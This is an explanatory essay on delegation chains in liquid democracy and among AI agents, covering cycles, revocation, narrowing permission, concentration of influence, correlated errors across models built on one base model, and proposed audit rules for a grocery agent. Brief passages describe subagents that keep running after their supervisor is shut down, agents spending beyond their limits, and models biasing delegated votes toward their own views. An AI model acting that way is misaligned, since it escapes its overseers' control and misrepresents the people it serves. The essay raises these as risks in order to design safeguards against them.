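A simpler precaution is to send Mara's own words along with the order. The supermarket's agent could then compare the shakes with "healthy dinners" directly. If it interprets her words correctly 90% of the time, that rate stays the same however many agents came before it. Mara would lose some privacy, since every agent in the chain would see what she wrote.

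### Chains in which nobody votes

If Chloe gives her vote to Ana, the three friends form a cycle. None of them votes, so all three votes are lost, along with those of anyone who delegated to them. In *Binary Voting with Delegable Proxy*, Christoff and Grossi (2017) calculate the chance that a whole electorate loses its votes this way if every combination of choices is equally likely. Each of n voters can vote yes, vote no or delegate to one of n − 1 others, so the chance that everyone delegates is ((n − 1)/(n + 1))ⁿ. For large n, this approaches 1/e², or about 13.5%. Christoff and Grossi don't consider this a realistic estimate, since people don't choose delegates at random.

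The developers of LiquidFeedback, a liquid-democracy platform, think cycles of delegation are harmless because a delegation is suspended whenever the person who made it votes. Brill, Colley and colleagues model this in *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (2026) with default delegations, which apply only when a person doesn't vote. Suppose Ana names Ben as her default, Ben names Chloe, and each of the three votes on 30% of issues, independently. If Chloe names nobody, her vote goes uncast 70% of the time, Ben's 49% and Ana's 34.3%. If Chloe names Ana, the figure is 34.3% for all three. Fewer votes go uncast with the cycle, so people have a reason to form one. Brill and colleagues prove that when willingness to accept someone as a delegate is always mutual and nobody is certain to vote or to abstain, every group of linked voters in a stable arrangement contains exactly one cycle.

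Cycles are less useful among AI agents than among the three friends, any of whom might turn up and vote. A planner and a supermarket's agent could send a task back and forth, each charging a fee, without either placing the order. A limit on handoffs would end the loop. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a permission system for AI agents, requires each grant of authority to have a smaller depth than the grant it came from, and an agent at depth zero can't delegate. A grant that starts at depth three therefore allows at most three handoffs. Mara's agent still has to notice that no food is coming and tell her.

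### Answers that don't fit together

Ana might also give different questions to different delegates. Suppose her housing co-op is voting separately on repairing the roof, building a playground and raising dues, and it can't afford both projects without higher dues. Her delegates on the roof and the playground vote yes, and her delegate on dues votes no. Each may have a sensible plan, but Ana ends up voting for both projects and against the dues increase needed to pay for them.

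To prevent this, voters would have to monitor all their delegates and change a delegation whenever a conflict arose, which Christoff and Grossi consider highly unrealistic. They outline an alternative in which Ana starts with her own answers and copies her delegates' answers only if those are consistent with one another. This requires her to have an opinion on every question, which delegation was supposed to make unnecessary.

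Rankings can go wrong in the same way. Brill and Talmon's *Pairwise Liquid Democracy* (2018) proposes letting a voter delegate each comparison between two candidates separately. The delegates' answers may put A above B, B above C and C above A, or a delegation cycle may leave some comparisons blank. Escoffier and colleagues report that deciding whether such a partial ballot can become a consistent ranking is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large ballot.

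Subagents, which another agent enlists, can produce similar conflicts. One might buy flights for Friday while another books a hotel from Saturday. Or two might each see $40 left in Mara's budget and each spend $25, together exceeding it. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) therefore requires a system to reserve shared resources in a single indivisible step, so that checking the balance and setting the money aside happen together. This prevents the overspending but not the mismatched dates. Mara's agent should check the whole plan before any subagent pays, since it may be the only one that sees all the parts.

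### Delegations that never settle

People may keep changing their delegates in response to what others do. Escoffier and colleagues give an example with three voters. Ana would most like Ben to cast her vote, then herself, then Chloe. Ben's order is Chloe, himself, Ana, and Chloe's is Ana, herself, Ben.

Ana delegates her vote to Ben. When Ben delegates to Chloe, Ana's vote goes to Chloe too, so Ana takes it back. Chloe then delegates to Ana, which sends Ben's vote to Ana as well, so Ben takes his back. Now that Ben is voting again, Ana delegates to him, and Chloe takes her vote back because it would go to Ben. Although nobody has made a mistake, they are back where they were after Ana first delegated to Ben.

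Escoffier and colleagues prove that no arrangement of these three voters is stable, meaning that somebody always wants to change. For larger groups, deciding whether a stable arrangement exists is NP-complete. A stable arrangement is guaranteed, whatever people prefer, only if they can delegate just to their contacts and the network of contacts has no loops. Even when a stable arrangement exists, people who keep making their best available change may never reach it.

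This could matter more for software, because agents might complete in a second a loop that takes voters weeks. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to switch delegates mid-task when one performs badly, but note that switching has drawbacks. A designer could let Mara's agent replace the supermarket once, then require it to ask her before switching again.

### Backups, penalties and suspended delegations

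Ana could name a second and a third choice in case her vote gets stuck with Ben. Brill, Delemazure and colleagues (2021), in *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations*, show that such backups save votes but require a rule for choosing which of several chains a vote should follow. They compared rules on 1,000 simulated elections with about 1,000 voters each.

| Rule for choosing a chain | Average links | Links in the longest chain | Lowest-ranked choice used |
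|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest chain | 1.4 | 3.4 | 10.0 |
| Smallest sum of ranks | 1.9 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Highest-ranked delegate at each step | 5.0 | 22.9 | 3.0 |

The shortest chains sometimes relied on someone's tenth choice of delegate, while the rule that favored top choices produced chains of about 23 links. If each link were 90% reliable, a wish passed along a chain that long would be conveyed no more accurately than by a coin toss.

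Brill and colleagues also prove that a rule that picks chains only by comparing their ranks can't have two desirable properties at once. One is that each delegate sends all the votes they receive the same way. The other is that a voter and their delegate can't gain or lose voting weight if the voter copies the delegate's ballot. A rule that chooses all the chains together can have both properties, but its chains are nearly as long as those in the last row. For groceries, a short chain seems better. Mara could list two or three shops she accepts, and if none can deliver, the agent could ask her.

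A second remedy penalizes long chains. In *Generalizing Liquid Democracy to Multi-Agent Delegation*, Bersetche (2022) lets people split their votes among several delegates and removes a fraction ε of the remaining vote at every link. A chain of k links therefore loses 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ of the original vote. At 5% per link, three links lose about 14% and ten lose 40%. At least one stable arrangement exists for any penalty between 0 and 1, but this isn't guaranteed without a penalty.

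The penalty keeps a small change in delegation from causing a large jump in voting weight. Suppose Ana and Ben delegate everything to each other, so both votes disappear. If Ben then keeps 0.1% of whatever reaches him, the votes circulate until he has collected both in full. With a 5% penalty, nearly all of their weight is lost before he can collect it, so he ends up with very little.

The drawback is that people at the far end of a long chain count for less than everyone else. They can avoid this by copying a delegate's ballot themselves, but that defeats the purpose of delegating. Bersetche shows that a smaller penalty reduces such distortions. Mara's agent could use a similar rule for money and cut the spending limit by a quarter at each handoff, from $40 to $30 to $22.50. That would limit what a distant subagent could waste, but the proof about stability wouldn't apply, because the subagents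 aren't choosing who should represent them.

Letting people suspend their delegations works differently. In the model of Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues (2026), in *Power in Liquid Democracy*, each person relies on their delegate with probability p and otherwise votes directly. The vote of someone one link away reaches the delegate at the end with probability p, and that of someone two links away with probability p². A chain of ℓ links therefore adds

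p + p² + … + p^ℓ = p(1 − p^ℓ)/(1 − p)

expected votes, which never exceeds p/(1 − p). If people delegate half the time, a three-link chain adds 0.875 votes on average, and no chain adds more than one. Counting names on the chain would give three. If they delegate 90% of the time, the limit rises to nine.

Grossi and colleagues conclude that passing votes on naturally limits power once people can suspend their delegations. This is true of a single chain, though many chains can still end at one delegate. The limit also depends on people turning up to vote themselves. Mara uses an agent so that she doesn't have to think about groceries, so her p is probably close to 1. Still, she should be able to suspend the agent by acting herself. If she buys fruit on Saturday, the agent's Sunday fruit order should lapse, and notice of this has to reach the supermarket's agent in time.

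### Narrower permission at each link

Designers of AI agents have a similar remedy called attenuation, in which each agent passes on only part of the permission it holds. In *DelegateGuard*, a new grant must stay within the purpose, data, operations and destinations of the grant it came from. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds limits on things like cost and irreversible effects, and these limits can be lowered along the chain but never raised. Mara's agent could give the supermarket's agent $15 to spend on fruit this Sunday. The supermarket's agent could then give the courier's agent an address and a delivery time, but no money.

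*Access Control for Agentic AI* proves that if each grant of authority lies within the one before it, the last lies within the first, so delegation can't enlarge anyone's authority. But the proof assumes that each agent's credential contains the actual limits rather than a label like "groceries," and that the software checking the credential can evaluate those limits.

Deciding which of two permissions is narrower is easy for money and harder for purposes. A $15 limit is narrower than a $40 limit, but "healthy food" isn't clearly narrower than "groceries" if it includes vitamin pills. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that the comparison depends on the domain. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), it remains unsettled how to describe a task in terms that are precise enough for machines and understandable to users.

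The proof also depends on the first grant being real. If Mara never gave permission, valid signatures on every later link would show only that the agents had accurately passed on a permission the first agent made up. The chain should therefore begin with something Mara did, such as switching on grocery orders. Her agent can still pass along an inference, such as that she seems to prefer apples, but it should label the inference as a guess and keep it separate from the permission.

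A delegate can stay within a valid grant and still go against Mara's wishes. Permission to spend $15 on fruit, for example, lets it buy a pineapple she may not want. Tomašev and colleagues would let an agent delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely, and would have it split up any other task. Someone can easily check an order for "two kilos of apples by ten on Sunday", but only Mara can judge whether a purchase counts as "something nice for Sunday", and splitting up that task won't help much. Her agent should settle questions of taste itself or with her, and delegate only the errands.

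### Making revocation reach the last agent

When a person withdraws an agent's permission, every agent it delegated to also has to lose permission at the same time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes someone shutting down a supervising agent while its subagents keep running unseen. Mara might switch off her agent on Friday and still receive the planner's dinners every week.

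An expiry date gives Mara some protection. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes credentials that expire at a set time and that the owner can revoke sooner. If the supermarket's credential is set to expire at noon on Sunday, it stops working then even if her cancellation never arrives.

To revoke authority faster, the system has to check the whole chain. *AGENTCAP* (2026) starts from the last agent's credential and works back to the original grant, looking for a revocation at every link. It never relies on a record that the chain was valid earlier. The extra work is small. *Access Control for Agentic AI* cites a technical report on a similar system, which took about 0.22 milliseconds per link. But the check is only as current as the list of revocations it uses, so a shop that can't reach the list should hold the order.

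Sometimes an agent should keep working after a revocation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as another independent chain of permission supports it. If one courier's agent brings both Mara's groceries and her medicine, canceling the groceries shouldn't stop the medicine. But the two chains are independent only if she authorized them separately. If her grocery agent arranged both deliveries, shutting it down should end both, and she should get a warning about the medicine first.

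*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends checking authorization at every privileged action, not just at the start of a task. For Mara's order, the most important check comes just before the supermarket takes payment. Until then, her cancel button can stop the purchase, but afterwards she may have to ask a company she didn't choose for a refund.

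## Limiting how much influence gathers in one delegate

Many delegation chains can end at the same person, even when each chain is short. Suppose Ana's housing co-op has 101 members and must decide whether its roof will last another winter. Each member has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. A majority is then right about 98% of the time, because individual mistakes mostly cancel out. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and are each right more than half the time, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

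Now suppose one member, Chloe, is a surveyor and is right 80% of the time. If everyone else gives her their vote, the co-op is right only 80% of the time, even though she is a better judge than the other members. The co-op's accuracy also falls when far fewer members delegate to her. In this table, the members who don't delegate vote for themselves and are right 60% of the time.

| Votes Chloe casts, out of 101 | Chance that the co-op is right |
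|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 11 | 95% |
| 21 | 86% |
| 31 | 80% |
| 101 | 80% |

Once a delegate has 31 votes, she practically decides the matter alone. When she is wrong, 51 of the other 70 members would have to be right to outvote her, and on average only 42 of them are.

Delegation can still be a good idea. If members were right only 52% of the time, a majority of 101 would be right about 66% of the time, so they would do better to trust Chloe. The harm comes from relying on one person's judgment, however good it is, so they would do better still with several surveyors. Nine delegates as good as Chloe, with equal shares of the votes, would be right 98% of the time, and fifteen would be right 99.6%.

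### Why careful voters can't prevent it

Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021) prove in *Liquid Democracy* that choosing a delegate sensibly isn't enough for Ana to avoid the problem. They assume that people delegate only to someone they know who is more competent than they are by at least a fixed margin, an assumption that favors delegation. They consider "local" rules, under which each voter decides using only whom they know and which of those people are more competent. A local rule can't take into account how many votes Chloe already has.

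"Liquid Democracy: An Algorithmic Perspective" sets two requirements for a delegation rule. The rule should do no harm, meaning that any loss of accuracy compared with direct voting shrinks to nothing as the electorate grows, whatever the network looks like. It should also have positive gain, meaning that in some large electorates it improves accuracy by at least a fixed amount. No local rule can meet both requirements.

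The proof starts from the second requirement. A rule that ever helps must sometimes have people delegate, so in some situation it does so with a fixed probability. Suppose that situation is knowing ten people, three of whom are more competent. Kahng and colleagues build a large network in which many voters are in that situation and all know the same three experts. They add a separate group of voters and adjust its accuracy so that direct voting almost always succeeds, but only with the help of the votes that the rule would give to the experts. If all three experts are wrong, the electorate is wrong. With experts who are right 80% of the time, this happens 0.8% of the time. The loss is small, but it doesn't shrink as the electorate grows, and with a single expert it would be 20%.

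A central authority can do better by capping the votes each delegate receives. The mechanism Kahng and colleagues propose repeatedly finds the voter whom the most remaining people would accept as a delegate, assigns those people to that voter up to the cap, and sets the group aside. It satisfies both requirements if nobody is almost always right or almost always wrong. The cap has to grow with the electorate, but more slowly than the square root of the logarithm of its size, which is about 3.7 for a million voters. The theorem limits how fast the cap can grow, not its value for a particular electorate, so it doesn't imply a cap of three for a million voters. But the proof does allow very little concentration of votes.

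The condition about extreme voters matters too. Suppose 50 members of the co-op are always right, 49 are always wrong, Ana is right a third of the time and Ben two-thirds. The co-op decides correctly if either Ana or Ben does, which happens about 78% of the time. If Ana delegates to Ben, the co-op is right only when Ben is, about 67% of the time. A single delegation to a better judge can therefore make the group's decisions worse, and a cap on weight could prevent this only by ruling out delegation entirely.

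Caragiannis and Micha reach a stronger negative result in *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy* (2019). Their network has one expert, a group of followers who can delegate only to that expert, and partisans who always vote the same way. The followers are right half the time and the expert slightly more often. Whether delegating helps depends on how the partisans are split, which none of the followers knows.

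In one electorate, the partisans leave the correct side so far behind that it needs the expert and every follower. If all the followers delegate, it wins whenever the expert is right, which is about half the time. If fewer than half of them delegate, the rest would all have to vote correctly by luck, so it almost never wins. In another electorate, the correct side needs slightly fewer than half of the followers. Direct voting almost always succeeds there, but if half or more of the followers delegate, the remaining independent votes can't make up for a mistaken expert, and the chance of success falls to about half. Because the followers see the same thing in both electorates, any local rule they use will do nearly 50 percentage points worse in one of them than the better of full delegation and direct voting.

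Caragiannis and Micha also show that delegating to a slightly worse judge can help. Suppose 50 co-op members are always wrong, 50 are right 99% of the time, and Chloe is right 98% of the time. Under direct voting, the co-op is right only if Chloe and the 50 good judges are all right, which happens 59% of the time. If the good judges all give Chloe their votes, the co-op is right 98% of the time. Even a central planner who knew everyone's accuracy couldn't easily find such arrangements, because getting within 1/16 of the best achievable probability of being right is NP-hard.

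*A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* (2022) replies that this critique has little or no real-world relevance. That seems fair for the examples that require partisans to split in exactly the wrong proportions. The co-op's problem with Chloe is much more ordinary, because it requires only one popular expert and voters who would have decided well enough without her.

### Conditions under which delegation helps

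Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*, object that the negative results depend on the worst possible network. In their model, anyone may delegate to anyone, voters' competence varies at random, and voters delegate probabilistically instead of by a fixed rule. They look for conditions under which delegation works with high probability in large electorates.

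An earlier version of the paper, *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021), formally states that delegation does no harm if two conditions hold. The largest share of votes held by any one delegate must shrink toward zero as the electorate grows, and delegation must raise the average competence behind each vote by at least a fixed amount. Delegation also has positive gain if, in some electorates, it raises that average from clearly below one half to clearly above.

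The argument weighs the gain in average competence from delegation against the added risk from concentrating votes. With n voters and no delegate casting more than C votes, the standard deviation of the number of correct votes is at most about half the square root of n × C. For 10,000 voters and a largest weight of 100, that limit is 500 votes, or 5% of the total. If delegation raises average competence from 55% to 65%, the expected lead over a bare majority grows from 500 votes to 1,500, which is at least three standard deviations and therefore fairly safe. If one delegate held all 10,000 votes, the standard deviation would be nearly 5,000, and the same expected lead would give little assurance of a correct majority.

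Berinsky and colleagues prove that three patterns of behavior meet these conditions. In the first, people delegate with a fixed probability to a random person more competent than themselves. In the second, people delegate more often the less competent they are, but choose the delegate at random. In the third, people delegate with a fixed probability and are more likely to choose more competent people. In the last two, the largest weight grows only as fast as the logarithm of the size of the electorate.

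These guarantees hold for very large electorates, and when most people delegate, "very large" can mean larger than any real electorate. A formula in *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (Gölz, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) implies that, under the first pattern, if t people each delegate with probability d, the most popular kind of delegate can expect roughly t to the power d votes. In an electorate of a million, that is about 1,100 votes if half the people delegate, which is harmless, but about 260,000, or 26% of the total, if 90% do. At 90% delegation, the share falls only from 41% in an electorate of ten thousand to 26% in one of a million. People who use software so that they never have to think about a vote would delegate at a rate near 90%.

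### Naming two delegates

A cap on one delegate's influence is hard to enforce. Gölz and colleagues cite LiquidFeedback's developers, who point out that people blocked from delegating to someone can copy that person's ballot, which leaves the influence in place and makes it harder to see. Gölz and colleagues propose a voluntary alternative in which each person who delegates names two people they trust, and the system chooses between them to limit the largest weight any delegate holds.

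In this model, people join one at a time, and each newcomer either votes or delegates to randomly chosen earlier members. If newcomers name one delegate, the largest weight grows at least as fast as a fixed power of t, the number of people who have joined. This is because many chains of delegation already end at a delegate who represents many people, so a newcomer who picks someone at random is likely to end up with that delegate too. If newcomers name two, the system follows both chains to the people who would cast the vote and picks the one with less weight. The largest weight is then log₂(ln t) plus a constant. The log₂(ln t) term is 3.8 for a million people and only one higher for a trillion.

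The proof builds on a known result about throwing balls into bins. If each ball goes into a random bin, some bins get quite full. The fullest bins stay lower when each ball goes into the emptier of two random bins, because a bin can then reach a given height only if both bins drawn were already nearly that high. Such bins are rare, and drawing two of them is much rarer, so each extra level is far harder to reach than the last.

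Simulations with up to 5,000 people gave similar results, even when popular delegates attracted more newcomers. Most of the benefit came from the second name, and a third added little. Some benefit remained when only a fraction of people named two. But choosing between the two names at random was about as bad as naming only one, so the system has to know each delegate's current weight.

Naming two people helps only if the names lead to different delegates, so the benefit also disappears if popularity influences the choice too strongly. In one simulation, where the chance of choosing someone rose with the square of their popularity, 99% of delegators named the same person twice and almost all the votes went to one delegate.

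### Delegated votes in practice

The best-known case is the German Pirate Party, which adopted LiquidFeedback in 2010 and had more than 10,000 active users on the system at its peak. A linguistics professor who held no party office collected so many delegations that his "vote was like a decree", according to Der Spiegel. Many users questioned whether the system was democratic and stopped taking part.

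Researchers who analyzed the party's daily records from 2010 to 2013 found that a few "super-voters" held considerable power. According to Gölz and colleagues' summary of the findings, these people didn't fully use it to change outcomes and in many cases voted with the majority. This is more reassuring about those people than about the system, since a delegate who usually agrees with the majority still decides the close votes, and anyone who wants to bribe or pressure the party knows whom to approach. *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (2025) argues that critics of LiquidFeedback overstate the danger by treating delegations as static. Like the work on suspended delegations, it suggests that passing votes on can help regulate influence when people also vote for themselves.

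Blockchain organizations have tried delegated voting with real money at stake. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, runs largely on code and puts other decisions to a vote of its token holders, usually with one vote per token. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) cites a 2023 count covering 21 DAOs. In 17 of them, fewer than ten token holders or fewer than ten delegates controlled more than half of the voting rights. Delegation isn't the only cause. Anyone can buy votes by buying tokens, and turnout is so low that a few large holders can easily dominate.

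Small design choices may concentrate influence further. Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford who has studied delegation in DAOs with Miyazaki, advises in *What happens when anyone can be your representative?* against listing potential delegates by how many votes they already have, because this encourages people to choose the same ones. In the two-name simulations, a strong preference for popular delegates made the remedy fail. A website that lists the most popular delegates first could produce that preference in people who have no view about any of them.

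Laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results on whether delegation makes groups more accurate. Berinsky and colleagues ran six experiments with 168 participants in total, all in groups whose members already knew each other. For each topic, people either answered a set of yes-or-no questions or delegated the whole set, unseen, to another participant. Later they answered the questions they had delegated, so the researchers could compare the same group's accuracy with and without delegation. Across more than 11,000 votes, less competent people delegated more often, and more competent people received more delegations. Overall, delegation made groups more likely to find the right answer.

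In *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting*, Campbell, Casella and colleagues compared delegating with abstaining in two experiments, one with a tightly controlled laboratory design and the other with a perceptual task. Some participants could delegate to better-informed people, while others could abstain. In both experiments, people delegated more than they should have, and groups did worse with delegation than when everyone voted or when people could abstain.

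The experiments differ in too many ways to show exactly why their results diverge, but Campbell and colleagues give a sound reason for using delegation sparingly. Each delegation removes an independent opinion, even when the delegate really is an expert. *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy* (Zhang and Grossi, 2021) shows how quickly this matters with an example in which two of five voters are right 90% of the time and the other three are right 60% of the time.

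| Arrangement | Chance that the group is right |
|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 87.7% |
| One weaker voter delegates to a stronger one | 91.8% |
| All three weaker voters delegate to stronger ones | 90.0% |
| Each weaker voter keeps 36% of their vote and splits the rest between the stronger two | 92.7% |

When all three delegate, one of the strong voters ends up with a majority and the other's vote no longer matters. The last row shows the best possible result, in which each voter's weight is proportional to log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the voter's accuracy. Someone who is right 90% of the time then counts 5.4 times as much as someone who is right 60% of the time. Setting these weights requires knowing everyone's accuracy, which few real groups do.

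The favorable experiments also provide little evidence about super-voters, because the groups averaged only 28 people. Berinsky and colleagues found the delegation behavior that their theory requires, but the Pirate Party's experience suggests that it may not persist among ten thousand strangers with a public list of popular delegates.

### When the vote is about what people want

These accuracy results all assume that one answer is correct. That assumption fits the decision about the roof but not a vote on whether the co-op should build a playground. Strnad distinguishes combining information, where voters share the aim of finding the right answer, from combining preferences, where they want different things. An agent voting on Ana's behalf about the playground succeeds if it votes as she would want, even if everyone else wants the opposite. Chloe's expertise is therefore no reason for the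 agent to give her Ana's vote.

With groceries, there is no majority to find, because each order is right or wrong for the person who receives it. If Mara's agent wrongly sends her crisps, a million correct orders to other people don't make up for it. Shared errors mean that many people get the wrong order in the same week, which could empty the shelves or overwhelm whoever handles refunds, but they don't make Mara's own order more likely to be wrong.

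Whether agents make the same errors can change the result of a vote. Suppose a city of a million people votes on a playground tax that 52% of them want. An AI agent casts each person's vote, and no agent casts more than one.

| Agents' mistakes | People whose agent votes against their wishes | Votes for the tax |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 52.0% |
| Each agent misreads its principal 10% of the time | 10% | 51.6% |
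| Agents misread 10% of supporters and no opponents | 5.2% | 46.8% |

The agents in the last row are more accurate than those in the row above, but they reverse the election result because their mistakes tend to favor the same side. Independent mistakes in both directions would mostly cancel. A company that reported only its average match rate would present the agents that got the election wrong as an improvement.

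The agents could abstain when they aren't sure what a person wants. Strnad finds that abstention compares well with delegation in votes that have a right answer. Here, if the agents abstained for the supporters they would have misread, the tax would do better but still lose, by 46.8% of the electorate to 48%. The people whose views are hard to infer all support the tax, so leaving them out also biases the vote. To avoid that bias, the agents would have to ask them what they want.

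### Many agents built on one model

A cap on votes per delegate does nothing in this city, because no delegate has any extra votes. What the agents have in common is a model, and probably also a default set of instructions from the company that provides it. Statisticians have a simple way to measure how much independent judgment a group like this contains. If n equally noisy agents have errors with correlation ρ between every pair, their average is as noisy as that of

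n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.3, ten agents count as 2.7 independent ones, and 1,000 count as about 3.3. A million do no better, because the figure can never exceed 1/ρ. If the correlation were 0.01, 1,000 agents would count as 91. The formula describes the noise in an average and doesn't say exactly how often a majority will be right, but it shows why adding more copies of a model soon stops helping.

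The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, but the errors of real models overlap a great deal. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but large and accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. Choosing a better agent could therefore also mean choosing one that makes the same mistakes as other people's agents.

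Those questions had right answers, so the figures don't directly measure how models misread people. Two studies from 2026 come closer. In Fulay and colleagues' simulated trustee votes, the votes drifted towards each model's own view. Fell's home-energy agents answered more alike than the people they represented. We can't tell from either study how large a shared lean would be in a real election, but the city's vote shows that even a small one could decide the result.

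Errors that are independent most of the time can also sometimes coincide. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) models voters who choose their delegates before public information arrives, such as an audit or a misleading report, and vote afterwards. The information makes some people more reliable and others less. The paper proves that, under these conditions, delegating to people who are better on average can do serious harm.

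Suppose a report on the co-op's roof is equally likely to be accurate or misleading. People like Ben ignore it and are right 65% of the time either way. People like Chloe rely on it, so they are right 95% of the time when it is accurate and 45% when it is misleading, for an average of 70%. If a large group of people like Ben vote for themselves, the majority is almost always right. If they instead delegate their votes evenly to 101 people like Chloe, the majority is almost always right when the report is accurate but only about 16% of the time when it is misleading, or 58% overall. A limit on the largest weight would not prevent this, because no delegate has much weight, and each is a better judge than Ben on average.

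Gilbert and colleagues suggest a cautious rule of delegating only to someone who is better by a clear margin whether the information is good or bad. A co-op choosing an AI agent would then compare agents separately on accurate and misleading documents instead of relying on a single average score. The rule may leave people with nobody to delegate to, since the agent that reads reports most closely may also be the easiest to mislead.

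### AI agents as shareholder voters

Shareholder voting may be the first place where influence gathers in one AI delegate. Large investors vote on thousands of company proposals a year and mostly follow the advice of two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, which together have over 90% of the market. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Hall writes that JPMorgan is reportedly replacing such advisers with an AI system called Proxy IQ for votes on $7 trillion of client assets. Hall, who receives consulting income from Meta and from the crypto arm of the investment firm a16z, tried to build a similar system.

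Hall gave one of Anthropic's Claude models instructions based on ISS's principles and tested it on 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right instructions, it agreed with ISS on more than 90% of them. But small changes to those instructions noticeably changed the rate of agreement, and rewording a proposal could flip the model's vote.

The 90% figure comes from only 35 proposals. If the system matched ISS on 32 of them, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 97%, and it could be lower on new proposals if Hall chose the instructions by how well they did on these. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often always voting no would have matched ISS. And it doesn't measure agreement with the shareholders, many of whom have never told anyone what they think about executive pay.

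A human adviser can also misread a badly written proposal, but a model's sensitivity to wording matters more for influence because, if thousands of funds use the same model, one change of wording could move all their votes at once. The wording is a public signal, like the report on the roof, but it is written by someone with an interest in the result. Hall imagines a future in which three AI systems control 80% of shareholder votes, and activists and companies tune their proposals to those systems instead of persuading shareholders.

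Hall also points out that whoever writes the instructions decides much of the outcome. Emphasizing "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability" changed how often the system agreed with ISS. If a provider makes one such phrase the default and most clients never edit it, the provider has something like the linguistics professor's power, even though no one explicitly delegated to it.

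### Counting influence by model

To limit this kind of influence, a voting system has to count votes by the model and default instructions behind them, as well as by delegate. The co-op could require every agent to disclose both. If 70 of its 101 members used the same model with the same defaults, the co-op would know that a close result might reflect the model more than the members.

It could then borrow the idea of naming two delegates. Each member would list two acceptable agents, and the system would assign the one that uses the less common model. As in the simulations, this works only if the two choices really differ. Suppose all members use agents on the same model, and those agents' errors have a correlation of 0.3. However many agents there are, they provide no more independent judgment than 3.3 agents with uncorrelated errors would. If half the members switch to another model, and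 errors across the two models have a correlation of 0.1, that limit rises to 5. If the correlation across models is 0.25, it rises only to 3.6. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that two leading models may be closer to the second case.

Mixing models can also hurt individual members. If one agent understands Ana much better than another, assigning her the worse one for variety would make her vote less accurate. In a vote about preferences, she is entitled to the agent that represents her best. It would be fairer to let her choose her agent and to deal with the shared lean directly, by asking a random sample of members how they would vote and comparing their answers with their agents' votes. In the city with the playground tax, a sample of 1,000 people would include about 52 whose agents had misread them. All 52 would be supporters of the tax, which would almost never happen if the mistakes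 were independent.

Hall recommends treating an AI system as one adviser among several, and having it warn the user when a small change in a proposal's wording would change its recommendation. That warning would be useful to Ana even if she were the only one to get it. If every agent in the co-op gives the same warning about a proposal, the members should probably read the proposal and vote for themselves.

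## Writing the agent's rules and testing them

A rule like "respect what Mara wants" is nearly impossible to enforce, because nobody can say what would count as breaking it. An auditor (someone outside the company who checks how the agent behaves) needs rules about particular actions. Here are nine such rules, each with a reason and a test.

| Rule | Reason | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Act only in areas the person has opened, such as groceries | A forecast doesn't authorize anything | Give the agent a log full of book purchases and permission only for groceries. It should buy no books |
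| Record the setting of each choice | The hour or a default can change what people pick | Draw 50 orders at random and look for the time, the options on screen and who chose |
| Don't act unasked where choices conflict | The log can't show which choice to follow | Invent shoppers whose choices flip with the hour, and count the unasked orders |
| Ask about a random sample of past orders | People regret some purchases that an agent predicts correctly | Compare the answers with the agent's own estimates |
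| Limit the total loss from unasked acts | Some mistakes are too expensive to learn from | Make the agent malfunction in a simulated shop and add up what it spends |
| Don't learn from choices the agent made or shaped | Its mistakes would otherwise confirm themselves | Add agent-placed orders of olives to a copy of the log. The forecast for olives shouldn't rise |
| Narrow permission at each handoff and let it expire | People can't watch agents they didn't choose | Revoke the first grant, then have the last agent try to pay |
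| Look for errors that many users share | Errors in one direction don't cancel out | Ask a random sample of users what they wanted, and see which way the agents erred |
| Record every act and put wrong ones right | People can't contest what they can't see | Place a forbidden order from a test account and time the refund |

These rules partly overlap with Mateescu's conditions for legitimate delegation, but most of the rules are narrow enough for an auditor to test using invented shoppers.

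### Running the tests

The permission test has to give the agent a reason to break the rule. The auditor could invent a shopper who has bought eleven volumes of a series, each on the day it came out, and then release the twelfth. The agent fails if it buys the book. A single pass shows little, because it takes about 300 in a row to be 95% confident that the agent breaks the rule less than 1% of the time. Even a 1% rate would mean many forbidden purchases for a company with millions of customers, so the payment system should also block them.

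A test of the loss limit could have the simulated shop report that every payment failed when it had gone through. A badly designed agent would keep trying. At $10 a try and one try a minute, it would spend $600 in an hour, even with a strict limit of $10 per order. If the payment company enforced a weekly limit of $40, the agent would have to stop after four tries.

Measuring how many customers endorse the agent's orders is harder because people ignore surveys. Suppose the auditor asks 200 customers about one order each that the agent placed without asking, and 114 of the 120 who reply are glad it did. That is 95% of the replies, but the share of all 200 who are glad could be anywhere from 57%, if everyone who didn't reply was annoyed, to 97%, if they were all content. The company should publish both ends of that range, and the auditor should phone some of the people who didn't reply.

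The agent's log needs more detail than a "Mara" or "agent" label beside each item, or the agent may count its own choices as evidence of what she wants. If the agent puts olives in the basket and Mara leaves them there, she may have wanted them or may not have noticed. If she searches for olives herself, or removes the ones the agent added, the agent learns much more. The log should distinguish these cases, and the agent should give little weight to items she merely left in.

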